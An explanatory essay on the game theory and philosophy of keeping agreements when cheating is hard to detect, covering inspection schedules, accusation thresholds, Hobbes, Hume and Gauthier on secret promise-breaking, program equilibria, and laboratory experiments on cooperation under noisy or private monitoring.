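| Visits before the annual check | Seals checked per visit | Total seals checked | Time needed per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 84 | 7 hours |
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| 3 | 46 | 138 | 3 hours 50 minutes |

One thorough visit requires the least checking. But other work may leave inspectors only two or three hours a day for the seals, so a seven-hour check could take several days at the site, and shorter visits might be cheaper.

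Whether six months is fast enough depends on how much the operator gains before discovery and how much it loses once discovered. An operator that gains 1 for every three months before discovery complies only if it would lose more than 2 when discovered.

### When should evidence lead to an accusation?

Inspections rarely show clearly whether a violation has occurred. Inspectors may find a tremor of uncertain origin, or production records that don't quite match the declared stock. O'Neill complains that talk of "detecting" violations hides this ambiguity. In 1979, the US defence secretary, Harold Brown, described how American intelligence graded verification systems by their chance of detecting a violation, with 90% or more counting as "high confidence". That scale doesn't account for false alarms, so a government could score 100% by treating any evidence as proof of guilt.

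O'Neill instead describes each system by a curve that plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate. Each point on the curve corresponds to a different standard of proof. The curve runs from the point where the government never accuses anyone and both rates are 0% to the point where it always accuses and both are 100%. A better system has a higher curve, which means more hits for the same rate of false alarms.

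Take a system whose hit rate is the square root of its false-alarm rate. If West demands strong evidence, it might falsely accuse East 1% of the time and catch 10% of breaches. With a weaker standard, the figures might be 25% and 50%. Avenhaus shows how an inspector that can bind itself should choose between such points. If a false accusation costs East 1, and d and b are still 1 and 4, East complies when

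h ≥ (1 + f)/5.

West meets this condition with a hit rate of about 21% and a false-alarm rate of 4.4%. It should not lower its standard of proof further, because East already complies and a lower standard would only lead to more false accusations.

If West hasn't bound itself, it has to judge each case on the evidence. Bayes' rule gives the odds of a breach:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of this evidence after a breach)/(chance of this evidence under compliance).

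Two rational analysts who agree about the evidence can therefore still disagree about whether there was a breach. If the evidence is four times as likely after a breach as without one, an analyst who initially put the probability of a breach at 10% should raise it to 31%, and one who started at 50% should raise it to 80%.

West should accuse East when the probability of a breach is higher than

cost of a false accusation/(cost of a false accusation + cost of missing a breach).

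If a false accusation and a missed breach are equally bad, the West should accuse when it thinks the probability of a breach is above 50%. If a missed breach is nine times as bad, the threshold drops to 10%, so the West should accuse without hesitation even if it thinks a breach is only as likely as not. O'Neill calls uncertainty about what to believe "ambiguity" and uncertainty about what to do "ambivalence", and a government can have one without the other.

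### How better verification can make an alarm less convincing

O'Neill argues that officials in the Reagan administration were wrong to seek verification that left as little ambiguity as possible, because improving a verification system can make the suspicious evidence it produces more ambiguous.

In O'Neill's example, West doesn't know how much East would gain from an undetected breach, and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. East loses 1 if it breaches and West accuses it, and gets 0 if it complies. For West, a false accusation is as bad as a missed breach. West replaces an old test with a much better one. East knows about the change, and both adjust their behaviour.

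| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| **Hit rate** | 30% | 76% |
| **False-alarm rate** | 20% | 10% |
| **Chance of a breach before the test** | 53% | 12% |
| **Chance of a breach after an alarm** | 63% | 50% |
| **Chance of a breach after no alarm** | 50% | 3% |

In 1,000 such situations under the old test, East breaches 533 times, which sets off 160 alarms. The 467 cases of compliance set off another 93, so 63% of the 253 alarms are genuine. Under the new test, East breaches only 116 times, which sets off 88 alarms. The 884 cases of compliance also set off 88, so when West sees an alarm, there is now a 50% chance that East breached.

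An alarm is now 7.6 times as likely after a breach as under compliance, up from 1.5 times, so it is about five times as strong as evidence of a breach. But the odds of a breach before the test result is known have fallen almost ninefold, so when an alarm goes off, West has good reason to doubt that East would have risked a breach.

West is still much better off. It is left at even odds in about 18% of cases, all of them alarms. Under the old test, it was at even odds in about 75% of cases, every time the test found nothing.

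West can't accuse East after every alarm from the new test, because East would then have no reason to breach, every alarm would be false, and West would stop believing them. In equilibrium, West accuses after about 62% of alarms, and East breaches only if it would gain more than 0.88. If West could bind itself to accuse after 66% of alarms, East would never breach. But West would then know that its accusations were false, and O'Neill doubts that a sensible government would carry out such a threat. This promise is harder to keep than a promise to inspect, because a false accusation can damage the treaty, while an unnecessary inspection wastes only money.

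A better test can even lead to more cheating. In a second example, O'Neill gives West a new test that mainly reduces false alarms. West uses it to accuse more cautiously, so its false-alarm rate drops from 24% to 10% and its hit rate slips from 46.7% to 46.2%. Because a breach is now slightly less likely to be caught, the chance that East commits one rises from 12.5% to 14.3%. Both sides still prefer the new test.

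O'Neill applies the same reasoning to a flash that an American satellite recorded near southern Africa in 1979. It looked like a nuclear explosion, and some commentators suspected a secret test by South Africa or Israel. Sceptics replied that the sea there was too rough for a sensible test site, although a state that wanted to hide a test might choose such a place precisely because nobody would expect it. O'Neill's model supports the sceptics on this point. When cheating becomes more costly, it becomes less likely, even though the observer demands stronger evidence before making an accusation.

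## Is it rational to keep an agreement one could break unseen?

Inspections deter only the breaches they might find. A self-interested party gains g and loses nothing from a breach that leaves no trace, as proved earlier, so it has an incentive to cheat. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether a wise person would cheat in that case.

### The ring, the Foole and the knave

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells of a Lydian shepherd who finds a ring that makes its wearer invisible, kills the king and takes over the kingdom. Glaucon argues that people agree to be just only as a compromise. They would most like to wrong others and go unpunished, and would least like to suffer wrongs they can't avenge, so they settle for neither wronging others nor being wronged. Someone with the ring no longer needs the compromise. Glaucon and his brother Adeimantus challenge Socrates to show that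 a just person is better off even if everyone thinks that person unjust. Socrates answers that injustice corrupts the soul, and that a corrupt soul is the worst misfortune anyone can suffer.

The Foole in Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), who has no ring to make him invisible, asks why he should keep his side of a bargain once the other party has performed. He already has the benefit, and keeping his promise would only leave him worse off. Hobbes replies that a society will accept or keep a promise-breaker only by mistake, and that nobody can sensibly rely on other people's mistakes for their safety. If the others find out, the Foole will be left to survive alone.

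The sensible knave in Hume's *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) agrees that honesty is usually the best policy and follows it as a rule, but cheats when the gain is large and the damage to public trust is small. Hume admitted that such a person would be hard to convince by argument. He appealed instead to peace of mind and the satisfaction of knowing one's own integrity, and added that knaves who mean to cheat in moderation often get carried away and are caught.

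Hobbes's reply works like the grim trigger and has the same limits. Robson (2015), in *Two Psychological Defenses of Hobbes's Claim Against the "Fool"*, quotes Gregory Kavka's objection that breaking a covenant is reasonable if the risk of discovery is small enough and the gain large enough. With g at 1 and δ at 0.9, a "small enough" risk is one below about 11%. If exposure is impossible, Hobbes's reply gives the Foole no reason to keep the covenant. Patience matters too. Robson imagines a person with three months to live, who hardly seems foolish to cheat on a contract if they can conceal it for that long and spend the money on something meaningful.

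Robson tries to rescue Hobbes's conclusion by pointing to harms that don't depend on being caught. The first few betrayals cause strong guilt. Later ones cause less, but a person who has stopped feeling guilty cheats more often, which makes eventual discovery more likely. A habitual cheat may also come to see everyone else as untrustworthy, which is an unpleasant way to live.

In the model, guilt reduces g, the gain from a breach. If the guilt outweighs what the breach would otherwise gain, the agreement holds even when the breach leaves no trace. This makes cheating irrational for more people than Hobbes's argument does, but not for a Foole who feels no guilt and cheats only occasionally.

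### Can gossip expose a cheat?

Hobbes and Hume both assume that news of a breach spreads. *Covenants and reputations* (Vanderschraaf 2007) examines how it would have to spread. In its model, members of a community meet in pairs, and each can perform, double-cross the other or refuse to deal. If either refuses, both get 0. If both double-cross, each loses c. The other payoffs are the same as the villages'.

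The option to refuse to deal makes punishment easy to recognise. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, an onlooker who sees someone cheat can't tell whether that person is breaking an agreement or punishing a past offender. When members can refuse to deal, honest ones punish by refusing, so anyone who cheats is an offender.

Under what Vanderschraaf calls the Humean strategy, people perform with innocent partners and refuse to deal with guilty ones. A person becomes guilty by cheating an innocent partner, or by dealing with a guilty one at all. Suppose the community hears a public announcement of each offence with probability p. If everyone has a partner in every round, Vanderschraaf's condition for honesty becomes

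δ ≥ g/(g + p).

This rearranges to p ≥ g(1 − δ)/δ, the same threshold as for two villages. The scheme also depends on everyone hearing the same news. If no announcement comes, even the victim must keep dealing with the cheat, because the community might mistake a victim who retaliated alone for an offender.

Vanderschraaf then removes the announcements and simulates a community that relies on gossip. People wander over a grid of 2,500 squares, usually 70% occupied, and sometimes meet. The temptation g and the loss c are both 1, and ℓ is 2. Partners who deal with each other swap blacklists of known cheats, and honest traders refuse to deal with anyone on their list.

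In an earlier simulation by Richard Gaylord and Louis D'Andria, the cheats double-crossed every willing partner but never lied, and their reputations soon ruined them. Vanderschraaf's cheats double-cross only some of the time and add their victims' names to the blacklists they pass on. Honest traders then shun the victims, so they never hear from them who the real cheat is.

| Cheats' share of the population | How often they cheat | Do they lie about victims? | Who does better on average |
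|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Always | No | Honest traders |
| 95% | Always | No | Cheats |
| 50% | One time in three | Yes | Cheats |
| 50% | Three times in four | Yes | Cheats at first, honest traders after about 600 rounds |
| 25% | One time in three | Yes | Cheats at first, honest traders later |
| 75% | One time in three | Yes | Cheats, while honest traders lose money |
| 90% | Three times in four | Yes | Cheats, by a growing margin |

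Gossip works when most people are honest or when the cheats are greedy, but otherwise it can fail badly. Vanderschraaf concludes that we can't rely on reputation to enforce agreements unless some institution, such as a credit bureau or a trusted judge, makes offences public.

The simulations are weaker evidence about whether cheating is deterred than about who prospers. They compare the average payoffs of two groups whose strategies never change, so they don't show whether a single honest trader would gain by becoming a cheat. The honest traders also believe every blacklist they receive. The earlier result that gossip can support cooperation even in quite large groups applies to people who choose their strategies more carefully.

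### What if the Foole had the ring?

A liar with a good reputation already has some of the power of Gyges' ring. In *The Invisible Foole*, Vanderschraaf gives the Foole the ring and adds the power to look like somebody else. The Foole can make an agreement while impersonating someone, take the benefit and vanish, and the community will punish the person impersonated. The Foole doesn't believe in God or worry about a corrupt soul, so neither the threat of hell nor Socrates' answer would deter the Foole. Only the loss of ordinary benefits, such as other people's labour and goods, could give the Foole a reason to be honest.

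One of Vanderschraaf's two replies is that the ring might fail or get lost. Suppose the community forgives ordinary offenders who make amends, but never forgives anyone found to have used a ring. Suppose also that a ring fails with probability p in each round, and that failure exposes everything its owner has done with it. A Foole who has used it once then has nothing more to lose by using it again, so the choice is between always complying and cheating until caught, which gives the familiar threshold. With g at 1 and δ at 0.9, a ring that fails at least once in nine rounds on average is too risky to use. A breach that nobody detects at the time may also come to light years later.

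The other reply applies to a Foole who is certain the ring will always work. The victims can't punish the culprit, but each time they are cheated they may lose patience and stop dealing honestly with anyone. This can start a contagion like the one among the anonymous traders, and the Foole then loses the cooperation that made cheating profitable. Vanderschraaf reports folk theorems for both replies, with the proofs in an unpublished manuscript.

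Vanderschraaf calls both replies inconclusive, because nothing guarantees that a community will be so unforgiving. The second reply is especially weak against Hume's knave, who cheats too rarely to damage public trust much. In a large town where a few people always cheat, one more cheat makes hardly any difference, as the theorem on committed cheats showed.

Both replies also work only if the breach leaves some trace. The ring hides who cheated, but the victims still know that somebody did. A rival state sees no such sign of a secret stockpile, so the proof about undetectable breaches still holds. Anyone who rejects its conclusion has to question its assumptions about the parties.

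### Judging character before the deal

In *Morality and Advantage*, Gauthier (1967) describes two nations with a disarmament pact. If both care only about their own advantage, they will "adhere openly and violate secretly". Each would prefer that neither cheat in secret, since it loses more from the other's hidden weapons than it gains from its own. So each has a reason to make its own violations easier to detect. Gauthier concludes that where this is impossible, purely prudent nations can't get the full benefit of the pact. Moral nations could, although each would benefit only from the other's morality.

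In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier argued that it can be rational for an individual to keep an agreement they could break unseen. He compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser does whatever brings the most benefit at the time. A constrained maximiser keeps mutually beneficial agreements, even when breaking them would bring more benefit, as long as the other party seems likely to keep them too. With anyone else, a constrained maximiser behaves like a straightforward one.

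If people could see one another's dispositions perfectly, nobody would make agreements with straightforward maximisers, and constrained maximisers would do better. *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained* (Esmaeili, 2021) describes how Gauthier moves from this ideal case to a more realistic one in which people are "translucent", so that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty. Because people judge each other's dispositions before they make an agreement, it makes no difference whether anyone could see a breach.

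Gauthier gives a person 1 for exploiting a partner, 2/3 for mutual cooperation, 1/3 for no cooperation and 0 for being exploited. These are the villages' payoffs with g and ℓ both at 1, on a different scale. In this calculation, p is no longer the chance of detecting a breach:

- p is the chance that two constrained maximisers who meet recognise each other and cooperate.
- q is the chance that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one misjudges them and gets exploited.
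- r is the share of constrained maximisers in the population.

Everyone starts from the 1/3 they would get without cooperation. A constrained maximiser meets another with probability r and gains 1/3 if they recognise each other. With probability 1 − r, the partner is a straightforward maximiser, who exploits them with probability q at a cost of 1/3. A straightforward maximiser gains 2/3 by exploiting a constrained one. The expected payoffs are therefore:

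constrained: 1/3 + rp × 1/3 − (1 − r)q × 1/3

straightforward: 1/3 + rq × 2/3

The constrained maximiser does better when rp − (1 − r)q > 2rq, which rearranges to

p/q > (r + 1)/r.

| Share of constrained maximisers (r) | p must be more than this many times q |
|---|---|
| 99% | 2.01 |
| 90% | 2.1 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 25% | 5 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 1% | 101 |

Suppose half the population are constrained maximisers, p is 80% and q is 10%. A constrained maximiser then gets 0.45 on average and a straightforward one gets 0.37. If p falls to 60% and q rises to 25%, the constrained maximiser gets 0.39 and the straightforward one gets 0.42, so the straightforward maximiser does better.

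In terms of temptation and loss, the condition is

p/q > 1 + g + ℓ(1 − r)/r.

The required ratio doesn't depend on the discount factor, so the argument works even if two people meet only once. ℓ still matters, as it did for fearful parties, because someone who trusts on the basis of character will sometimes be wrong. Raising ℓ from 1 to 6 would raise the required ratio at r = 50% from 3 to 8.

*Translucent Players* also models people who meet only once, but they detect intentions instead of lasting dispositions. In *Translucent Players* (2016), cooperating costs a player c and gives the other b. Let α be the chance that a player who decides to defect gives this away, so that the other defects too, and let β be the chance that the other would otherwise cooperate. Cooperating is worth βb − c and defecting is worth (1 − α)βb, so cooperation is rational when

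αβb > c.

The villages' payoffs correspond to b = 2 and c = 1. For cooperation to be rational with these payoffs, a player must have at least a 50% chance of giving away a plan to cheat, even if they are certain that the other player means to cooperate. When the villages met repeatedly, an 11% chance of detection was enough. The requirement is higher here because a player who is found out loses only one round of cooperation instead of all future cooperation.

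### Choosing to be trustworthy

Gauthier's argument treats r as fixed, but r depends on what everyone else chooses to be. The condition can be rewritten as

r > q/(p − q).

If p is 80% and q is 10%, a person should become a constrained maximiser only if more than one in seven other people already are. When nobody else is, a constrained maximiser finds no one to cooperate with and is sometimes exploited. The choice between dispositions is therefore an assurance game, with one equilibrium in which everyone is trustworthy and another in which nobody is.

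Franssen (1994) makes a related criticism in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*. After improving Gauthier's model by including accidental exploitation, Franssen argues that the model's conclusion holds only for a single person who joins a population of simple rule-followers. When two rational people each choose a disposition in response to the other, both will choose constrained maximisation only under very demanding assumptions.

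One such assumption, according to *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996), is that people are not only good at reading character but also know that everyone else is, and know that they all know this. The article also corrects Gauthier's early claim that constrained maximisers do better as long as they have any chance of making an agreement. The chance must be high enough to make up for the times they are exploited.

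### Why not fake it?

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, points out that it would be better still to seem trustworthy without being so. Such a person would be admitted to every agreement and could break any of them when doing so was to their advantage. Gauthier replied that people are too translucent to sustain this pretence. Koons (1994) states the argument as a comparison of probabilities, in which people are more likely to take someone for a constrained maximiser if that person is one.

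This is plausible, but when half the population is constrained, the formula requires p to be more than three times q. Skilled liars raise q by fooling people, and they may also lower p, because people who have been fooled become suspicious of honest strangers. Dean (1997), in *A Defence Of Constrained Maximization*, accepts that if everyone became much less translucent, straightforward maximisation could become the rational policy.

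Gauthier's answer to the ring therefore depends on how well people can read one another. If a ring could hide both its owner's actions and character, the argument would fail. Gauthier's reasoning may also apply better to people than to states. Neighbours who have known each other for years have some basis for judging character, but a treaty often outlasts the government that signed it.

### Why not drop it when the moment comes?

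Suppose someone sincerely becomes trustworthy and makes an agreement, and the other party then keeps its side. The first person would now gain by abandoning that disposition. If it was rational to become a constrained maximiser to win cooperation, it should be rational to change back once the cooperation is secured. Dean attributes this objection to the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh.

Parfit makes a similar objection to Gauthier's principle that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it. He imagines that you and I are alone on a desert island and can read each other's dispositions. You regularly threaten to set off a bomb unless I obey you. To avoid becoming your slave, I make myself disposed to ignore all threats, so that you will see that threatening me is useless. Then, in a momentary lapse, you threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut. The principle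 implies that it is rational for me to refuse, although I know that we will both die.

Gauthier once accepted this conclusion, but later revised the principle so that a person must still have reason to think that acquiring the disposition made their life go better. Parfit then changes the example so that ignoring threats once saved my life. Acquiring the disposition did make my life go better, so the revised principle still requires me to die rather than give up a coconut.

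The obvious repair is to say that acting on a disposition is rational only while having it is beneficial. It is then rational for me to hand over the coconut. But the same repair allows people to break promises in secret. Being trustworthy benefits people while they negotiate an agreement, but when the time comes to keep it, they would do better if they could stop being trustworthy just long enough to cheat. Parfit grants that a person might be unable to change so quickly, but he thinks this explains why they keep the promise without making it rational to keep it.

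Gauthier tried to separate promises from threats. According to MacIntosh (2022), his 1984 theory counted it as rational to carry out both, while his 1994 theory covered only assurances. The payoffs explain the distinction. Someone who makes an agreement and keeps it gets 2/3, which is less than the 1 they could get by cheating but more than the 1/3 they would have had without an agreement. Someone who carries out a failed threat usually ends up worse off than if they had never made it. This distinction handles the bomb and coconut cases, but Parfit could still ask why someone who has already received the benefits of an agreement should give up the extra 1/3 they could get by cheating.

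Dean defends Gauthier by evaluating policies instead of separate acts. Dean argues that if a policy is the best one for a situation, it would be perverse to call it wrong as soon as the situation arises. A person who planned to keep a promise when tempted hasn't learned anything new when the temptation comes. Dean also notes that a constrained maximiser gets the chance to exploit a partner only if the partner has misjudged what the maximiser will do. Straightforward maximisers fail to cooperate even when they understand each other perfectly.

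Parfit credits Shelly Kagan with another objection to using self-interest to argue for a different theory of rationality. Under the standard theory, the rational act is the one that is best for the person choosing. Suppose it is rational, by that standard, to believe Gauthier's theory. The two theories conflict, so Gauthier's is false if the standard theory is true, and if the standard theory is false, its support for believing Gauthier's carries no weight. Dean replies that the theories agree when everyone else's behaviour is fixed, and conflict only when one person's choice affects how others choose. Others' behaviour can be fixed when someone chooses a policy, so the standard theory could be right about which policy to adopt and still be wrong in general.

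Late in his career, Gauthier gave up trying to derive cooperation from the standard theory. *Rational Deliberation*, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his selected writings, quotes his later view that this theory is mistaken. On his view, it is rational in a prisoner's dilemma to do one's part in an outcome better for everyone than mutual defection.

Parfit and Gauthier disagree less about behaviour than this dispute suggests. Both accept that it can be in a person's interest to become someone who keeps promises even when breaking them would go unseen. They disagree about whether keeping the promise is then rational. The other party to an agreement needs to know only whether its partner has this disposition and can't drop it at will, not whether acting on it is rational.

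### Programs that read each other's code

A computer program can meet both requirements, because others can read its code and it can't decide to do something else at the last moment. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied players who submit programs to play a one-round prisoner's dilemma for them. Each program receives the other's code before it chooses a move. Consider this one:

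*If the other program's code is identical to mine, comply. Otherwise, breach.*

If both players submit this program, each gets 1. A player who submits anything else faces a breach and gets at most 0. Neither can gain by switching, even though there is only one round and nobody has to observe the moves. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. He also proved a kind of folk theorem, in which suitable programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as they could guarantee for themselves.

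The program above would breach the agreement if paired with a copy of itself that had one extra space. In 2014, Mihály Bárász and colleagues used a theorem of mathematical logic to design more robust programs, which comply if they can prove that the other program will comply. Two such programs can cooperate even if different people wrote them differently.

Caspar Oesterheld proposed a simpler design in 2019. With a small probability ε, the program complies without looking at the other program. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, each simulation starts another until one eventually complies without looking. Every program in the chain then copies that move.

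Suppose g and ℓ are both 1 and ε is 1%. A player whose program always breaches gets 2 one time in a hundred and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.02, while a player whose program complies gets 1. The simulations are long, averaging about a hundred steps, but they work against any opponent whose program finishes running.

Here, each player reads the other's decision rule instead of detecting its acts. In Gauthier's terms, p is 100% and q is 0. But each player has to know that the code it reads is the code that will run. A player who could display a cooperative program and secretly run another would be able to cheat unseen, as with the ring, getting 2 and leaving its partner with −1.

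### Cooperation between parties who reason alike

Some philosophers think two parties could cooperate without reading each other's code or character if they knew that they reasoned in the same way. The parties might be two copies of a program in separate rooms, or twins who nearly always make the same decisions. Each must choose once whether to keep or break the agreement, and neither will ever find out what the other did.

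Let s be the probability that the other party makes the same choice, whichever choice that is. Given that a party complies, its expected payoff is s − (1 − s)ℓ. Given that it breaches, its expected payoff is (1 − s)(1 + g). Complying looks at least as good when

s/(1 − s) ≥ 1 + g + ℓ.

With g and ℓ both at 1, s must be at least 75% for complying to have an expected payoff at least as high as breaching. If the twins make the same choice 90% of the time (s = 90%), the expected payoff is 0.8 for complying and 0.2 for breaching. The condition on s doesn't include a detection probability or a discount factor, so it can be met even if a breach would leave no trace.

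Decision theorists disagree about whether a party should use this calculation. Evidential decision theory recommends the act with the highest expected payoff given that one performs it. A twin's compliance is strong evidence that the other twin complies too. Causal decision theory evaluates an act only by its effects. One twin's choice has no effect on the other's, so breaching adds 1 to a twin's payoff whatever the other does. Causal decision theory therefore recommends a breach even when the twins are exact copies.

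The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that this case is a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose when someone has already made a reliable prediction of the choice. Defenders of evidential decision theory point out that twins who follow it usually get 1 each, while twins who follow causal decision theory get 0. Causal theorists reply that the comparison is unfair. They say that a twin who complied would have done better by breaching, given what the other did, and that causal reasoners do badly only because their twins don't cooperate.

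This disagreement affects the proof about undetectable breaches, which compares complying with breaching while holding the other party's behaviour fixed, as causal decision theory requires. An evidential reasoner would reject that comparison when the parties are similar enough, because breaching would be evidence that the other party is breaching in the same round. The two theories need not disagree about programs that read each other's code. A player's choice of program affects the other program's move, so a causal reasoner has as much reason as an evidential one to submit a cooperative program.

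Similarity has to extend to the final decision. If one twin thinks it can safely cheat because the other reasons alike and will comply, the other has probably had the same thought. Some evidential theorists also argue that people who know their own motives learn little more about their twin from the act itself. A twin who feels tempted to cheat already has evidence that the other is tempted too, and complying despite the temptation may add little further evidence about the other. If this is right, the value of s that a party should use when choosing could be much lower than the twins' record of agreement suggests.

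For most parties, s is probably too low anyway. Two states with different institutions and fears might make the same choice 60% of the time. Complying would then have an expected payoff of 0.2 and breaching 0.8, so both theories would recommend breaching.

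## What do people and firms do when cheating is hard to see?

The theory assumes that people work out and make the choice that benefits them most. Economists have tested this by paying volunteers to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma while controlling what each player sees. To imitate a discount factor of 0.9, the computer has a 10% chance of ending the game after each round, so nobody knows which round will be the last. When a game ends, players start another with a new partner.

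### More noise, less cooperation

For *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy* (2009), Aoyagi and Fréchette recruited 240 students at Ohio State University. In each round, two players each chose a low output (cooperating) or a high one (cheating). Each earned 25 points if both chose low and 16 if both chose high. If only one chose high, that player earned 28 and the other earned 15. In the notation of the villages example, g is 1/3 and ℓ is 1/9.

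In most versions, players didn't see each other's choices, only a noisy number that averaged 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had and 16 if neither had. They learned their earnings only when the game ended, so they couldn't use them to detect cheating sooner. The table shows average earnings after the first two games, on a scale where constant mutual cheating is 0% and constant mutual cooperation is 100%.

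| What players saw | Highest payoff in theory | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Each other's choices | 100% | 85% |
| A number with a little noise | 95% | 77% |
| A number with moderate noise | 49% | 70% |
| A number with a lot of noise | 0% | 47% |
| Each other's choices, but with a new partner every round | 0% | 42% |
| Nothing until the game ended | 0% | 27% |

The theoretical figures for the noisy versions match the earlier formula for losses from false alarms. With a little noise, a very low number is 7.4 times as likely if one player has cheated, so the players can lose as little as 5% of their payoff to false alarms. With a lot of noise, it is only 1.2 times as likely, a ratio too small to support any agreement when g is 1/3.

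Players cooperated less as the noise increased, as the theory predicts, but their payoffs changed much less than the theoretical maximum did. Payoffs were below that maximum when cooperation should have been easy and above it when cooperation should have been impossible. In the last row, a breach left no trace while the partner could still respond, yet players achieved about a quarter of the value of cooperation.

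Some of this cooperation came from inexperience. Average payoffs began at almost the same level in every version, then rose in those where cooperation was possible in theory and fell in the others. By the last game, 85% of players in the first group cooperated in the opening round, compared with 41% in the second. The payoffs also made cooperation unusually attractive. In two other experiments without lasting partners, cooperation fell to about 5% or less, a difference Aoyagi and Fréchette attribute to their choice of payoffs.

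### Giving the benefit of the doubt

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, used a different kind of noise with 384 people at Harvard. The computer sometimes reversed a player's move and told only that player, so the partner saw the move but couldn't tell an accident from real cheating. A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner got 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the version of the game. After each round, the game had a 7/8 chance of continuing.

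When the computer reversed one move in eight and the partner gained only 3 points, the only equilibrium was for both to cheat in every round. Players in that version still cooperated 32% of the time. In the other three versions, where cooperation could be an equilibrium, they cooperated 49% to 61% of the time.

For the version in which the partner gained 8 points, the table shows how the error rate affected behaviour.

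| Moves reversed by the computer | Cooperation in all rounds | Kept cooperating after the partner's first breach | Returned to cooperation after punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| One in sixteen | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| One in eight | 59% | 66% | 32% |

Players were much more lenient when a breach might have been an accident, and many told the experimenters that this was why. If the computer has a one-in-eight chance of reversing each move, there is an 88% chance that it will reverse at least one in an eight-round game between two people who always mean to cooperate. Leniency therefore made sense, because two players who both used the grim trigger would seldom get through a game without a breakdown in cooperation.

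But many players were more lenient than they should be according to the theory. One of the most common strategies was to punish only after two breaches in a row. It isn't an equilibrium strategy here, because a partner can exploit it by cheating every other round. Fudenberg and colleagues found no clear evidence that anyone did so. But in the version where the partner stood to gain 8 points and the error rate was one in eight, they estimated that 23% of players always cheated, even though cooperative strategies earned more. FORRT's page on *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* lists one replication, which was successful, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016.

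### When each player has private evidence

Private evidence should be much harder to use. In the earlier example, the villages' plan failed because each village ignored its own scout's reports of a breach.

*The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) tested this with 206 people at New York University. They all played a game with the same expected payoffs (g = ℓ = 0.36) and a discount factor of 0.9. One group saw each other's choices. The other two groups saw signals that reported each choice correctly 90% of the time. In one of these groups, both players saw both signals, and in the other, each player saw only the signal about the other player's choice.

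| Monitoring | Cooperation in the first round | Cooperation in all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 65% | 46% |
| Noisy and public | 73% | 58% |
| Noisy and private | 61% | 46% |

These rates come from the last four games of each session, when players had some experience. Players with private evidence did not cooperate less than those with perfect evidence. They cooperated significantly less than players with public evidence in the first round, but the difference over all rounds was not statistically significant. It is also surprising that players cooperated more with noisy public evidence than with perfect evidence, and other experiments have had mixed results on whether a little noise helps or hurts.

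Private evidence probably worked so well partly because some players really were cheating. In the first round, 39% of players with private evidence cheated, so a bad signal correctly indicated cheating about 85% of the time, and players had good reason to believe it. Theorists had to add deliberate breaches to their models to make bad reports believable, but in a group of ordinary people, some cheat without any such plan. Aoyagi and colleagues mention a similar interpretation, in which a mix of different players replaces one player who randomises.

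Players also adapted to the kind of evidence they had. According to the version that Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette published in 2019, players used more complex and more lenient strategies when evidence was noisy than when it was perfect. According to the 2015 version, players who had begun to punish were less forgiving when their evidence was private than when it was public.

Cooperation is much more fragile when partners keep changing. In theory, the threat that cheating will spread through the group can support cooperation even then, if players are patient enough. Aoyagi and colleagues report that John Duffy and Jack Ochs tested groups small enough for this threat to work, but the players couldn't sustain cooperation. In later experiments by Gabriele Camera and Marco Casari, cooperation survived only in very small groups.

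### Punishing too much and too little

Under the belief-free strategy described earlier, each player reacts to bad reports just strongly enough to make the other indifferent between complying and cheating. When reports are less accurate, cheating changes them less, so the reaction has to be stronger.

*Accuracy and Retaliation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama, 2016) tested this with 108 students in Tokyo. Each student played some games with private signals that were right 90% of the time and others with signals that were right 60% of the time. The temptation to cheat, g, was only 2/9 and the discount factor was about 0.97, so cooperation was possible in theory even with the 60% signals.

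| Signal accuracy | Cooperation overall | Cooperation after a good signal | Cooperation after a bad signal | Difference | Difference the theory requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 67% | 85% | 34% | 51 points | 24 points |
| 60% | 36% | 44% | 27% | 17 points | 94 points |

Players reacted more strongly to good evidence than to poor evidence, the opposite of what the theory requires. This seems natural, since a signal that is wrong 40% of the time is a weak reason to punish anyone, but it left almost no deterrent when the evidence was poor. At the average rates in the table, a player gained 0.22 by cheating with either kind of signal. With accurate signals, the cheat then lost about 0.48 in the next round because the partner cooperated less. With poor signals, the loss was only about 0.04, so a player would have done best by cheating in every round.

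Kayaba and colleagues compared each student's behaviour under the two levels of accuracy, and no student came close to the change the theory predicts. If real parties behave like this, better monitoring will deter cheating more than the theory implies, because it makes breaches easier to see and people more willing to respond to them. Weak monitoring will deter cheating less than the theory implies, because people who doubt the evidence will hesitate to act on it.

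Certainty can also have drawbacks. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, adapted Awaya and Krishna's idea that firms can discover cheating by comparing their sales. They analysed the choices of 136 students in Konstanz, who could chat for two minutes before each game. Both players saw two signals, one about each player's choice, and each signal was wrong 20% of the time. The two signals always matched in one group if the players had made the same choice, while the errors were independent in the other group.

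In the first group, a mismatch meant that exactly one player had cheated. When only one player cheated, a mismatch occurred 68% of the time. With g and the discount factor both at 0.8, the earlier formula requires a detection rate of only 20%, so cooperation was easy to sustain in theory with matching signals. With independent errors, cooperation narrowly failed to be an equilibrium.

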